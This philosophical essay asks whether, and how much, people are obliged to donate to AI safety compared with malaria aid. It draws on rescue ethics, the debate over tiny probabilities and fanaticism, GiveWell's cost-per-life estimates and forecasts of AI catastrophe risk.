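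Pummer thinks that someone who is permitted to refuse to help can still act wrongly by helping badly. If you have $6,000 to spend, he thinks you ought to save two people through a malaria charity at $3,000 each rather than spend it all on rescuing one stranger in a pond, unless you have some further reason to prefer the pond rescue. Your past sacrifices may excuse you from spending the money, but once you decide to spend it, they don't excuse saving one person when you could save two.

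Pummer's account is vague about when the permission begins. He compares permitting reasons to a breakwater that grows until it can withstand the tide of reasons to help, but he doesn't explain how to tell when it is high enough. A woman who has given away a tenth of her income for twenty years can't work out from this whether she may stop. This is a real gap, but any view between Singer's strong principle and no duty at all has to draw a line somewhere, and a vague line can still have clear cases on either side. Counting future sacrifices seems more troublesome, because a man who plans to leave his estate to charity could excuse himself today by citing costs he may never bear.

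Sterri and Moen (2020), in *The ethics of emergencies*, think we must save a drowning child no matter how much we have given to charity or how many children we have already rescued. If Sterri and Moen are right, the sacrifices we have made over our lives can excuse us from the next donation but not from the next emergency, so something other than the size of those sacrifices must explain the difference.

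### Emergencies as mutual insurance

Sterri and Moen begin with a passer-by who would ruin $3,000 worth of clothes and electronics by saving a child from a pond. They compare him with someone who could give $3,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which they assume would save one life on average. The cost and the expected benefit are the same, yet most people think only the passer-by is obliged to help.

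Their explanation draws on insurance, which suits large losses that are rare and hard to foresee. If thieves steal one car in a hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can each pay $100 to replace the stolen one. Insuring against dirty cars would be pointless because every car gets dirty. On average, owners would pay in at least as much as they got out, and they would take less care to avoid mud.

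Sterri and Moen think the norms for emergencies work like an insurance policy that nobody has to sign. Anyone might choke in a restaurant or get a foot stuck in a railway track, and would then need the nearest person to help immediately. We all benefit from other people's readiness to do this, and we contribute by being ready ourselves. Someone who leaves a child in a pond is free-riding on an arrangement that protects him too. The arrangement would become intolerable if we also had to help with every missed deadline and unpaid restaurant bill.

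The need for malaria nets is foreseeable, anyone with money can help meet it, and it will last as long as the poverty behind it. People who responded to every such need as they would to a drowning child would live in a constant emergency, and Sterri and Moen think they would fail as friends, parents and workers. Institutions usually deal better with constant needs. People may still have a duty to give a substantial part of their income to charity, but Sterri and Moen regard this as a separate duty of beneficence, and they don't think we can infer its strength from the pond case.

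Sterri and Moen apply the insurance model to a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. You are on your way to sell your Rolex and use the money to save three children from malaria when you see a child drowning, and you have no time to take off the watch. On the insurance model, you should jump in, because the arrangement would collapse if people could excuse themselves by saying they were about to donate. Pummer would give priority to the larger number unless some further reason favoured the child in the pond. Sterri and Moen don't treat the norm as absolute, though. They think it would arguably be right to let one child drown if that would save a thousand people elsewhere, even if others had good reason to blame you.

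They also accept larger losses than Barry and Øverland do. Because a rescuer has no time to calculate, they suggest a simple norm with no upper limit on the property he may have to sacrifice, and they want the community to repay him afterwards. They treat limbs differently because the community can't give back a lost leg. They stop short of insisting that Bob must give up his life savings.

But if the duty depends on mutual benefit, it should be weaker towards people who can't return the favour. A toddler can't rescue anyone, and a tourist may soon leave for good, but nobody thinks we may let them drown. Sterri and Moen could reply that we owe each other whatever help people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. But people who didn't know whether they would live in a rich suburb or a malarial village would also want to be helped if they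 ended up in the village.

Barry and Øverland sketch a contract that avoids this result. The parties know how likely each of them is to need help, and Barry and Øverland expect them to agree on a duty to make moderate sacrifices to help others. The affluent can hold out for a weaker duty because they know they are unlikely to need rescuing. This makes the agreement realistic but gives little reason to think it fair.

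The insurance reasoning also applies beyond emergencies. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine uses it to defend giving to food banks, which meet a constant need. A safety net is worth something even to people who never fall into it, as fire insurance is to people whose houses never burn, so anyone who benefits from its existence ought to contribute. Sterri and Moen could accept this, since nobody has to drop everything to support a food bank. But then a constant need only changes the duty from rushing to help to paying regularly, and the payments could still add up to a large sum.

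### Malaria every year, AI perhaps once

A woman who earns $60,000 and gives a tenth of it to malaria charities gives $6,000 a year, a little more than it costs to save a life. Over forty years she gives $240,000 and saves nearly fifty people, yet when she retires there may well be as many people who need saving as when she started. Her situation is like Lisa's, except that her rescues are spread over decades. The iterative approach implies that she should have given much more, whereas on Pummer's view her past sacrifices help justify stopping, and more so with each gift.

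Someone who gives the same amount to AI safety can't count rescues in this way. Her money might pay for a few weeks of a researcher's time. The research might help a company make a system safer, but this will save lives only if the system would otherwise have caused a disaster. The iterative approach is persuasive when a donor could certainly save one more child with one more small payment. She is never in that position, so when she applies the approach, she can only ask whether her next $200 reduces the risk enough to be worth giving.

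An AI safety donor's costs add up even if her money never saves anyone. A swimmer who goes out ten times and brings back nobody has as good a claim to a rest as one who brings back ten people. If lifetime cost is what matters, the AI safety donor has the same permission to stop as a malaria donor, provided that she chose her causes sensibly.

The danger from AI might not last as long as poverty, because researchers might learn to control powerful systems or a catastrophe might happen first. A time limit would make a large difference to someone in Lisa's position. Timmerman grants that giving up nearly everything might not seem so unreasonable if she had to do it only once, but her life is unbearable because she can never rebuild it.

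Suppose a donor who earns $60,000 a year expects the danger to last ten years. She could give 40 per cent of her salary, or $24,000 a year, until the danger ended. Her total would be $240,000, the same as that of the woman who gave a tenth for forty years. A donor can therefore give much more each year to a short effort without giving more in total. Living on what remained of her salary for ten years would be hard, particularly if she was bringing up children, but she would have the rest of her career to recover.

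But she can't be sure when or whether the effort will end. Making one generation of AI systems safe doesn't guarantee that the next will be, so the work may continue for as long as companies build new ones. Even if the danger passes, children will still need malaria nets, and on the iterative approach the end of one danger frees her money for another. The time limit gives her some relief only if her ten hard years still count in her favour afterwards, as they do on the aggregative approach.

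On the insurance model, the danger from AI is a poor fit for the norms that govern drowning. Mutual insurance works because disaster strikes a few people at a time and the others can help, whereas an existential catastrophe could strike everyone at once. Sterri and Moen also say that an insurable loss should be unambiguous and hard to fake, but experts disagree about how serious the danger from AI is.

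The reasoning about food banks fits AI safety rather well, and better than malaria. A donor in Chicago will probably never need a malaria net, but she would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. If she leaves preventing one entirely to others, she is free-riding on work that protects her, which isn't true when she ignores malaria. This supports giving something towards AI safety, but not giving until she has little left.

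Changing careers is a different kind of sacrifice from giving money. A donor can divide her contribution into $200 pieces and stop after any of them. A mathematician who moves into AI safety, as Tsimerman has, may need a long time to become useful, so even on the iterative approach he has to consider a large sacrifice from the start rather than begin with one small rescue that he obviously owes. Barry and Øverland's point about sharing burdens also applies here. Other people can refund a donation or pay a researcher's salary, but they can't give him back ten years of the mathematics he would have done, just as they couldn't give back a lost limb.

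The size of the sacrifice also varies greatly between people. Barry and Øverland measure a sacrifice by its effect on a person's welfare. By that measure, someone who is bored with his job and would enjoy safety research for the same pay gives up nothing, and he may have a duty to move if he would do enough good. For another mathematician, leaving the subject might be as bad as losing a finger is for a pianist. Pummer would add that even the bored man has some claim to decide for himself how to spend his working life. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends a similar permission to give one's own projects extra weight, which he calls the agent-centred prerogative. But the bored man's claim is much weaker against a request to take a year's leave and find out whether he is good at the work.

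## Is a tiny chance of saving everyone a rescue?

Someone who works on AI safety for a year, or pays for another person to do so, will probably never save anyone. The passer-by at the pond expects to succeed, but he would have a duty to wade in even if the water were so murky that he had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the child in time, because half a chance of saving her life matters far more than his clothes. He would probably have to try even at one in ten. It is much less clear that he must ruin a good suit for one chance in a million, and the chance that a single donation prevents a catastrophe may be smaller still. But a catastrophe could kill billions of people, and their number might make up for the poor odds.

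### Not knowing whom, and not knowing whether

A donor may not know whom she will save, or whether she will save anyone. Pummer thinks that not knowing whom doesn't make much difference to her duty, but that whether she is likely to save someone matters a good deal. He uses a set of cases to separate the two.

In Concentration, as Muñoz describes it, paying gives one particular stranger, Alan, a 99 per cent chance of survival. In Closed Diffusion, a draw picks two people at random from a group of ten billion, and paying gives those two a 99 per cent chance of both surviving. No individual's chance of survival rises by more than about one in five billion, but two people will almost certainly live because of you. Pummer thinks you have a stronger requiring reason to pay in Closed Diffusion than in Concentration.

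In Open Diffusion, the number of survivors is also open. Suppose your money gives each of a thousand people an independent one-in-300 chance of being saved. There is then a 96 per cent chance that you save at least one. In Risky Diffusion, each person has the same one-in-300 chance, but either all of them live or all of them die. The expected number of lives saved is a little over three in both cases, but in Risky Diffusion there is a 299-in-300 chance that you save nobody.

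In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer briefly discusses Risky Diffusion as a possible exception to the duty to save the greater number. You may be required to pay $3,000 in Concentration but permitted to keep it in Risky Diffusion, even though Risky Diffusion has the higher expected value. This is a large concession from someone sympathetic to effective altruism, because a contribution to AI safety is a risky diffusion. In all likelihood, it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

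The concession is also hard to derive from the rest of his theory. If a low chance of success weakens each requiring reason in proportion, and the reasons to save different people add up, then a thousand reasons at one three-hundredth of their strength outweigh the single reason to save Alan. Something else must explain why you may refuse. Perhaps it is that when you refuse in Risky Diffusion, you have probably let nobody down. If the thousand die, there is a 299 in 300 chance that your money wouldn't have helped, in which case none of them could truthfully complain that you would have saved her. In Open Diffusion, somebody almost certainly could make that complaint, although neither you nor she will ever know that she is the one.

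Muñoz mainly objects that the book's treatment of risk consists mostly of raw intuitions, which some of Pummer's opponents have principled reasons to reject. Some philosophers hold the *ex ante* view, that we should look at what each person stands to gain at the time of choice. Alan's chances go up by 99 percentage points in Concentration, while nobody's go up noticeably in Closed Diffusion. Many of them also accept limited aggregation, on which we may add up people's claims only if they are of roughly similar size, so that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Together, these views favour saving Alan over saving two people picked by lot. Pummer is open to limited aggregation, so Muñoz thinks Pummer has to argue against the *ex ante* view or give up his verdict about Closed Diffusion.

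This would weaken the case for poverty relief as well as AI safety. A large gift of malaria nets is almost certain to save lives, but it may not improve any one child's prospects by much. Muñoz suspects that Pummer prefers an *ex post* view, which counts the claims people will predictably have once the outcome is known. But he finds no defence of that view in the book. Pummer does seem to need such a defence, because an ex ante view gives no reason to treat Open Diffusion and Risky Diffusion differently. Each of the thousand people has the same one in 300 chance in both cases.

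### Three thousand long shots

Risky Diffusion looks different if it happens often. Imagine many groups of a thousand people, each facing its own danger, and suppose that each payment buys one chance in 300 of saving one of the groups. If the chances are independent, the probability of saving at least one group after *n* payments is

1 − (299/300)<sup>*n*</sup>.

After 300 payments, the chance that you have saved at least one group is about 63 per cent, and after 3,000 it is over 99.99 per cent. By then you can expect to have saved about ten groups, or ten thousand people. At $10 a payment, you will have spent $30,000, which many people could afford over a working life. Someone who refuses every payment because it will probably achieve nothing is right about each one. But over her life she almost certainly lets thousands of people die whom she could have saved, so she can't excuse the whole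 series of refusals on that ground.

Small gifts to a malaria charity work much the same way. If saving a life costs $5,000 on average, a $50 gift has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of saving one. A person who gives $50 a month for forty years makes 480 such gifts, and if their effects are roughly independent, she has over a 99 per cent chance of saving at least one child.

Gifts to AI safety don't add up like this, because they all go towards preventing the same catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion dollars of research would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 and would never make anything worse. Then there is a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe was coming, a 9 per cent chance that one happens despite the research, and a 1 per cent chance that the research saves everyone. Even if donors spent a hundred billion dollars, they would have at most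 a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, because the risk was only 10 per cent to begin with. In the repeated version of Risky Diffusion, every group would have died without help, so there is no similar limit on what the payments can achieve.

The donors' chances of success aren't independent either. If researchers have misunderstood how a dangerous system would behave, everyone who funded their work fails together. A donor can support several lines of research, or divide her money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, but this gives her only a few separate chances.

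On the same invented figures, and assuming each dollar does equal good, a $1,000 gift has a one in 100 million chance of saving everyone. If the donor gives that much every year for forty years, her chance rises to one in 2.5 million. Each gift still saves an expected 80 lives, because there are about eight billion people to save. Whether she has a duty to give therefore depends on how much weight such a small chance should have.

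### Counting small chances in full

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that small chances should count for exactly what they are. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, was answering two recent essays whose authors said that utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances and so had no reason to vote. He took up an estimate that one vote in an American presidential election has about one chance in 100 million of deciding the result. There were 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was

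(average benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million − the costs of voting.

The tiny chance of deciding the election and the large number of people affected nearly cancel out. Voting is worthwhile as long as the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote. Parfit said he would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that the benefit would be that large.

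His other example was a nuclear engineer who might sensibly disregard a one-in-a-million risk that her reactor will kill one person. Most of us don't think she may ignore the same risk when a million people would die. Parfit later added that a reactor has many components. If a hundred reactors each have a hundred components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, the engineers run that risk a million times in a hundred days and should expect an accident fairly soon.

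The later version is more convincing, but it relies on repetition, which AI safety donors lack. The original example relies only on the number of people at risk, so it is closer to their situation. But the engineer would be killing a million people, and most of us think it is worse to expose people to a danger than to fail to protect them from one. We can agree that she must consider the risk and still doubt that a stranger must pay to reduce it. The example does show that a chance doesn't lose all moral importance merely by being small. Parfit made the same point more directly, observing that no one can plausibly claim "that a very tiny chance is no chance at all".

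Saving 80 lives in expectation isn't necessarily as good as saving 80 people. Under the standard theory of rational choice, which is based on axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, people should maximise expected utility. But Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that people can satisfy the axioms without maximising the expected number of lives saved, even if saving twice as many lives is exactly twice as good. They can, for example, prefer a certain rescue of one person to a small chance of saving many, so an argument against such caution has to come from ethics.

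Tarsney instead asks whether one option *stochastically dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A long shot doesn't dominate a certain rescue when we compare them in isolation, because the certain rescue is more likely to do at least a little good. But we are very unsure how good the rest of the world is, and once we add that uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often dominates. It may not if its high expected value comes from a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff. Tarsney can therefore support ordinary expected-value reasoning without applying it in every extreme case, and he doesn't have to name a probability below which we should stop using it.

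### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the extremes too. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines fanaticism as the claim that any probability, however tiny, of a sufficiently good outcome is better than the certainty of a lesser one, however good. There is a simple argument for this view.

Suppose you can save a hundred people for certain. A 99 per cent chance of saving 110 seems better. It also seems better to keep making such trades, each time lowering the chance by 1 per cent of its current value to save 10 per cent more people. If each trade is an improvement, then so is the whole series, and after enough trades you have a minute chance of saving an enormous number. To avoid this result, you have to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

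But the argument works only if the supply of people is unlimited. At this rate of exchange, you reach the world's population of about eight billion after about 190 trades, and you still have a 15 per cent chance of saving everyone. To get down to one in a million, you would have to accept much worse terms or count people who don't yet exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore accept every one of these trades without concluding that she should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody.

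Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems than accepting it. One is an absurd sensitivity to tiny differences in probability. If no payoff is large enough to make up for a probability below some threshold, then a trivial benefit with a probability just above the threshold is better than a vast benefit with a probability just below it, even when the two probabilities are almost identical.

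A stranger problem arises if we try to avoid fanaticism by saying that extra value counts for less as the world's total value grows. The worth of a long shot then depends on how much value the world already contains, including all the happiness and misery of the ancient Egyptians. A donor might have to find out how well they lived before choosing a charity. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a version of this argument against two later critics.

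This is a serious difficulty for theories that rank whole histories of the world. It is less of a problem if we ask only what we owe to people in danger, because we have no duty to rescue the Egyptians. Wilkinson also argues about which option is better, and a better option isn't always obligatory. It would be better to give up your legs to save a stranger, but you may refuse. A reader could accept Wilkinson's argument and still agree with Pummer about Risky Diffusion.

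### Rounding down to zero

Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper gives an example that makes fanaticism hard to believe. You have £1,500 to donate. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will very likely save a life with your money. Another wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue into the far future, though its staff would readily admit that this is probably physically impossible. If success would be good enough, the second charity still has the higher expected value.

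Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as if they were zero, however much is at stake. He has in mind cases such as Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying, so a large enough promise gives you a reason to pay. Monton warns that people who always maximise expected utility can end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

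His rule weakens the case for funding AI safety less than one might expect. He suggests a threshold of about one in 2,000 trillion, and the donor's one chance in 100 million is twenty million times higher. Dismissing her gift would require a much higher threshold, which would also affect everyday decisions. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million might have no reason to wear a seat belt on a short journey, since the risk of dying on any one such trip is usually lower than that.

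Any threshold has further problems. Almost every event becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Even if a catastrophe this century is quite likely, one between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 is improbable, and someone who ignored the risk in each hour separately would ignore the risk for the whole century. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets and a prize for each, every result has a probability of one in a billion, but it would be silly to ignore them all. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to new fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve these problems.

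A person who follows such a rule is also easy to exploit. Suppose her threshold is one in a million and she has a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of turning into a one-in-a-million chance of a fortune. Her overall chance is just under the threshold, so she treats the ticket as worthless and will pay a substantial sum to exchange it for the one-in-a-million chance itself, although this hardly improves her prospects. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who sets the probability of an event at zero will refuse every bet on it, even one that costs a penny and pays a billion pounds.

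Defenders of discounting can reply that the threshold below which a chance can be ignored is vague, like the number of grains of sand that make a heap. This partly weakens the objections, and ordinary people do ignore remote possibilities without going bankrupt. But a vague threshold is a poor excuse for avoiding a duty when the chance isn't clearly below it.

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that even if we should discount tiny probabilities, doing so wouldn't defeat longtermism. It also matters which probability we discount. Many people think the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is far too high to ignore on any sensible threshold. The chance that a particular donor prevents one is much smaller, and she could claim that only this smaller chance matters to her decision. She would then agree that the danger is real and that somebody should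 act, but deny that she has any reason to.

There is a position between fanaticism and its rejection. According to the *Summary* of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, people who dislike fanaticism would do better to adopt permissivism, on which a rational person needn't rank the long shot either above or below the certain good. Like Pummer's concession, this leaves the donor free to choose, but for a different reason. Pummer would release her from the duty because of what the gift costs her, and that excuse disappears if the gift is free. If pressing a button gave one chance in 100 million of saving humanity without any sacrifice from anyone, it would be very odd to think she could just as well not press it.

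### The donors as a group

Kosonen answers the donor who ignores her own small chance by looking at what many people could do together. The *Summary* of Kosonen's paper describes an asteroid heading for the Earth and a large number of defence systems. Each system has only a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid, but if all of them fire, they are almost certain to succeed. If each operator rounds her own chance down to zero, nobody fires and everyone dies. Kosonen concludes that people who discount probabilities below some threshold should apply that threshold to the operators' joint chance of success.

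A consequentialist may wonder why the joint chance should matter to any one operator. She controls a single system, and the others will fire or not whatever she does. If her own chance is negligible, it remains so even if thousands of other people have one too. If she counts small chances in full, she already has a reason to fire without considering the group. So only people who discount small chances need the appeal to the group, and they need some explanation of why an individual should care what the group can do.

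Parfit offers part of one. In his letter he imagined wounded men in a desert and donors who each have a pint of water. If each donor carries his pint to one man, much of it evaporates on the way. If they pour their pints into a water-cart, every man gets more to drink, but each donor contributes only a drop to any of them. It would be absurd to call the donors' gifts wasted. Parfit later defended the principle that each member of a group ought to act in a certain way if they would help people most by all acting that way, and if each knows this and believes that enough of the others will do so.

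Each pint in the water-cart certainly does a tiny amount of good, whereas each asteroid defence system will probably do none. But the principle seems just as plausible for the systems' operators. We would blame an operator who stayed in bed on the grounds that her system was unlikely to matter, at least if the others were at their posts.

Donors to AI safety are in a weaker position than the operators, because even together they may well fail or turn out not to have been needed. On the invented figures, a million people who each gave $1,000 would together have a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving eight billion people. Success would be far from certain, but the chance isn't tiny. If one person could buy the same chance for $1,000, hardly anyone would think she may keep the money. Pummer's concession is believable when a thousand lives are at stake and the price is $3,000, but it becomes less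 believable as the number of lives at stake grows to include everyone alive.

The joint chance also helps to separate AI safety from Pascal's Mugging. If a million people handed over their wallets, the mugger would still almost certainly be lying. Nor could a million donors make brain simulation possible if the laws of physics rule it out. A group has no duty to pursue a long shot that stays hopeless however many people support it, but it may well have a duty to pursue one that becomes reasonable with enough support. Whether AI safety is the second kind depends on what the research can achieve, which is only assumed in the invented figures.

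It is still unclear who has the duty. The reactor's operators know who they are and can coordinate, but a million potential donors have never met and have no way of deciding anything together, so it is odd to say that they have failed in a shared duty. However, strangers on a beach who could launch a lifeboat together are equally unorganised, and we expect them to start organising. Charities and research funds already do some of this for donors. Governments are even better placed, because a government that can spend a billion dollars makes one decision with one chance in a hundred of saving everybody. Its duty is much like that of the reactor's operators. An ordinary citizen's most natural share of that duty may be to pay her taxes and vote for politicians who take the danger seriously, which brings us back to Parfit's election.

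A group duty also differs from the duty of easy rescue in what each person must do. The passer-by must save the child whatever anyone else does. On Parfit's principle, a donor must contribute if she believes that enough others will, and if they won't, she may only have to encourage them. How much she must give when most of them do nothing is a separate dispute about fair shares. If she keeps her $1,000 while the others give theirs, the group loses a millionth of its budget and almost certainly nobody dies as a result. She may still have done wrong by leaving the work to others, but not the same wrong as a passer-by who leaves the child in the water.

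## What does a contribution to AI safety achieve, compared with one to aid?

Researchers can roughly measure how many lives malaria nets save by counting the children who receive them and checking how many survive, but they can only guess how many AI catastrophes safety research has prevented. The comparison is still worthwhile, because we can work out how much a contribution to AI safety would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to save more lives than the same contribution to aid.

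### The price of a life

The best-known figures for aid come from GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donors' money to the ones it thinks do the most good. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 through payments that encourage parents to get their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 through malaria nets. These are averages for its grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500.

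A net costs about $6 to deliver, so on these figures saving one life takes around 900 nets. Most of the children who sleep under them would have lived anyway. GiveWell uses trials of the programme, the local death rate and the charity's spending per child to estimate the cost of saving one who would otherwise have died. This cost varies a good deal from place to place. In March 2024, GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine. In Borno, Nigeria, the medicine cost $6 per child and GiveWell expected to save a life for about $3,500. In Togo, it cost $12 per child and the estimate was $6,500.

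GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and warns donors not to take them literally. These numbers depend on judgement calls, such as whether a programme will work as well in ordinary use as it did in a trial. GiveWell has recently begun to check some of its old predictions, and its staff described the results in a webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). They had expected a $17 million grant for vaccination payments to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now think it prevented about 8,000, mainly because each child cost half as much to enrol as they had assumed. A programme that installed chlorine dispensers at village water points did much worse because only a third as many people used the chlorine as GiveWell had expected. For malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the staff compared children born just before and just after the nets reached their province. Child deaths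 fell by close to the predicted 25 per cent, even though surveyors heard of fraud and of people using nets to build rafts.

Even these checks don't directly measure the number of lives saved. The figure of 8,000 still relies on an older trial for the effect of the payments. But the checks suggest that GiveWell's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three, and that GiveWell can detect such errors.

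An extra donation also tends to achieve less than the average one, because GiveWell tries to fund the best opportunities first. In its example, the first $1 million buys nets for the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 people at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 people at $8,000 each, so a donor who gives after the first million has been raised pays $8,000 per life saved.

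This matters more now that aid has more money. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, and warned that each further dollar would do less good than before (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*). GiveWell compares grants with giving cash to very poor people. It reported that its 2025 grants were on average about 16 times as cost-effective as that benchmark. It generally considered funding anything above eight times the benchmark, but by May 2026 it had lowered this minimum to six.

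$5,000 per life is still a reasonable starting point. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expects the money to save about 86,000 lives. That comes to just under $5,000 per life, even though some of the grants had other aims.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the newest large set of forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years.

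The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they were told to assume AI would progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures rise to 5 and 10 per cent. Experts also disagree about which scenario is closer to the truth. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in an earlier round, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had been the better match. That figure is a prediction of colleagues' opinions, so it can't be used as the probability of rapid progress.

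None of these is an estimate of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, so the chance of extinction must be lower, possibly much lower. An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), did ask about extinction. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. People who work on AI safety usually give higher figures, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried.

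In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or governments may ban it. If someone does build it, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or we may be able to detect and disable any system that would. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the risk is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. If that chance is one in ten instead, the risk is one in 10,000.

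Cappelen and colleagues think optimists would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. AI research attracts a lot of money and talent, competition makes a ban hard to agree on, people and powerful AI systems may want the same resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. These are good reasons not to treat the risk as zero, but they don't show that it is as high as one in 16 in a donor's lifetime. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they count a permanent loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

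### The break-even point

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to aid saves 200,000 people, or one in 40,000 of the about eight billion people alive now. To save as many people in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety work must reduce the probability of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. This calculation excludes people not yet born.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, contains one of the few published estimates of what money spent on AI safety could do. They assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they thought $1 billion of well-targeted spending would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth. At the low end of both estimates, the risk falls by 0.001 percentage points, which saves an expected 80,000 people now alive, less than half as many as the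 same money would save through aid. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose cautious figures, and their own case for AI safety relied on the benefits to future generations. If the risk is 1 per cent instead and the money still reduces it by a hundredth, it saves an expected 800,000 people now alive, four times as many as aid.

Gowers's figure of 0.1 percentage points for what mathematicians might achieve is forty times the break-even point, but he didn't say how much achieving it would cost.

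Other assumptions move the break-even point less:

- If an extra donation to aid saves a life for $10,000 rather than $5,000, the break-even point halves to 0.00125 percentage points.
- A small child saved from malaria might gain 60 years of life, while Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would cost the average person about 40. Counting years instead of lives therefore raises the break-even point by half, to 0.00375 percentage points.
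- If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity and not everyone, it rises tenfold, to 0.025 percentage points.

A billion dollars is also a large sum by the standards of AI safety. Coefficient Giving had directed $336 million to alignment research by 2025, about a third of what it has promised GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 alone. That figure excludes spending by other donors, governments and AI companies. Coefficient Giving says it is rapidly expanding its work on AI, but it gave no figure in its July announcement. The first billion dollars might buy more than later ones, as in aid, or less if the field has to train many of its researchers first.

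### One donor's $200,000

Suppose a woman gives away $200,000 over her life. This is generous but realistic, since Giving What We Can's *Our impact* estimates that the average person who pledges a tenth of their income will donate $100,000. If all $200,000 goes to aid that saves one life per $5,000, she saves about 40 people. The number could easily be 20 or 80, but if she spreads the money over several programmes and many years, she almost certainly saves somebody.

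If she gives it to AI safety instead, she pays for one 5,000th of a billion-dollar effort. Suppose the whole effort reduces the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, and each dollar contributes equally. Her donation then has a one in five million chance of preventing extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, it saves 1,600 lives in expectation, forty times as many as aid would save.

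The figure of 0.1 percentage points is only an illustration. The table shows what happens to her gift when it changes.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion (percentage points) | Chance that her $200,000 prevents extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5 million | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 50 million | 160 |
| 0.0025 | 1 in 200 million | 40 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500 million | 16 |
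| 0.0001 | 1 in 5 billion | 1.6 |

The largest result is 10,000 times the smallest, whereas GiveWell's recent checks found its estimates were off by a factor of about three at worst. Nobody has evidence that would settle which row is closest to the truth, but in every row she will almost certainly save no one.

The baseline risk limits which rows are possible. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes a hundredth of the risk, which sounds achievable. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the same cut would eliminate the risk, and nobody should expect a billion dollars to do that. A sceptic who puts the risk that low could still prefer AI safety to aid, but only if she thought the money would remove more than a fortieth of it.

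### Finding out whether the money worked

GiveWell had already paid for the chlorine dispensers when it learned that few people were using them, but it could avoid repeating the mistake. The charity's own monitoring had looked fine until a separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water. GiveWell then paid an outside group to repeat the measurements, and the group confirmed that the charity's surveyors had departed from their instructions.

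An AI safety organisation can't run a check like that on its main result. If no catastrophe happens, its work may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. If one happens, few people may be left to learn from it. Researchers can test intermediate steps, such as whether a new method detects deception in an AI model, but a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Coefficient Giving, which funds both causes, says feedback is stronger for GiveWell's work than for many other areas it supports.

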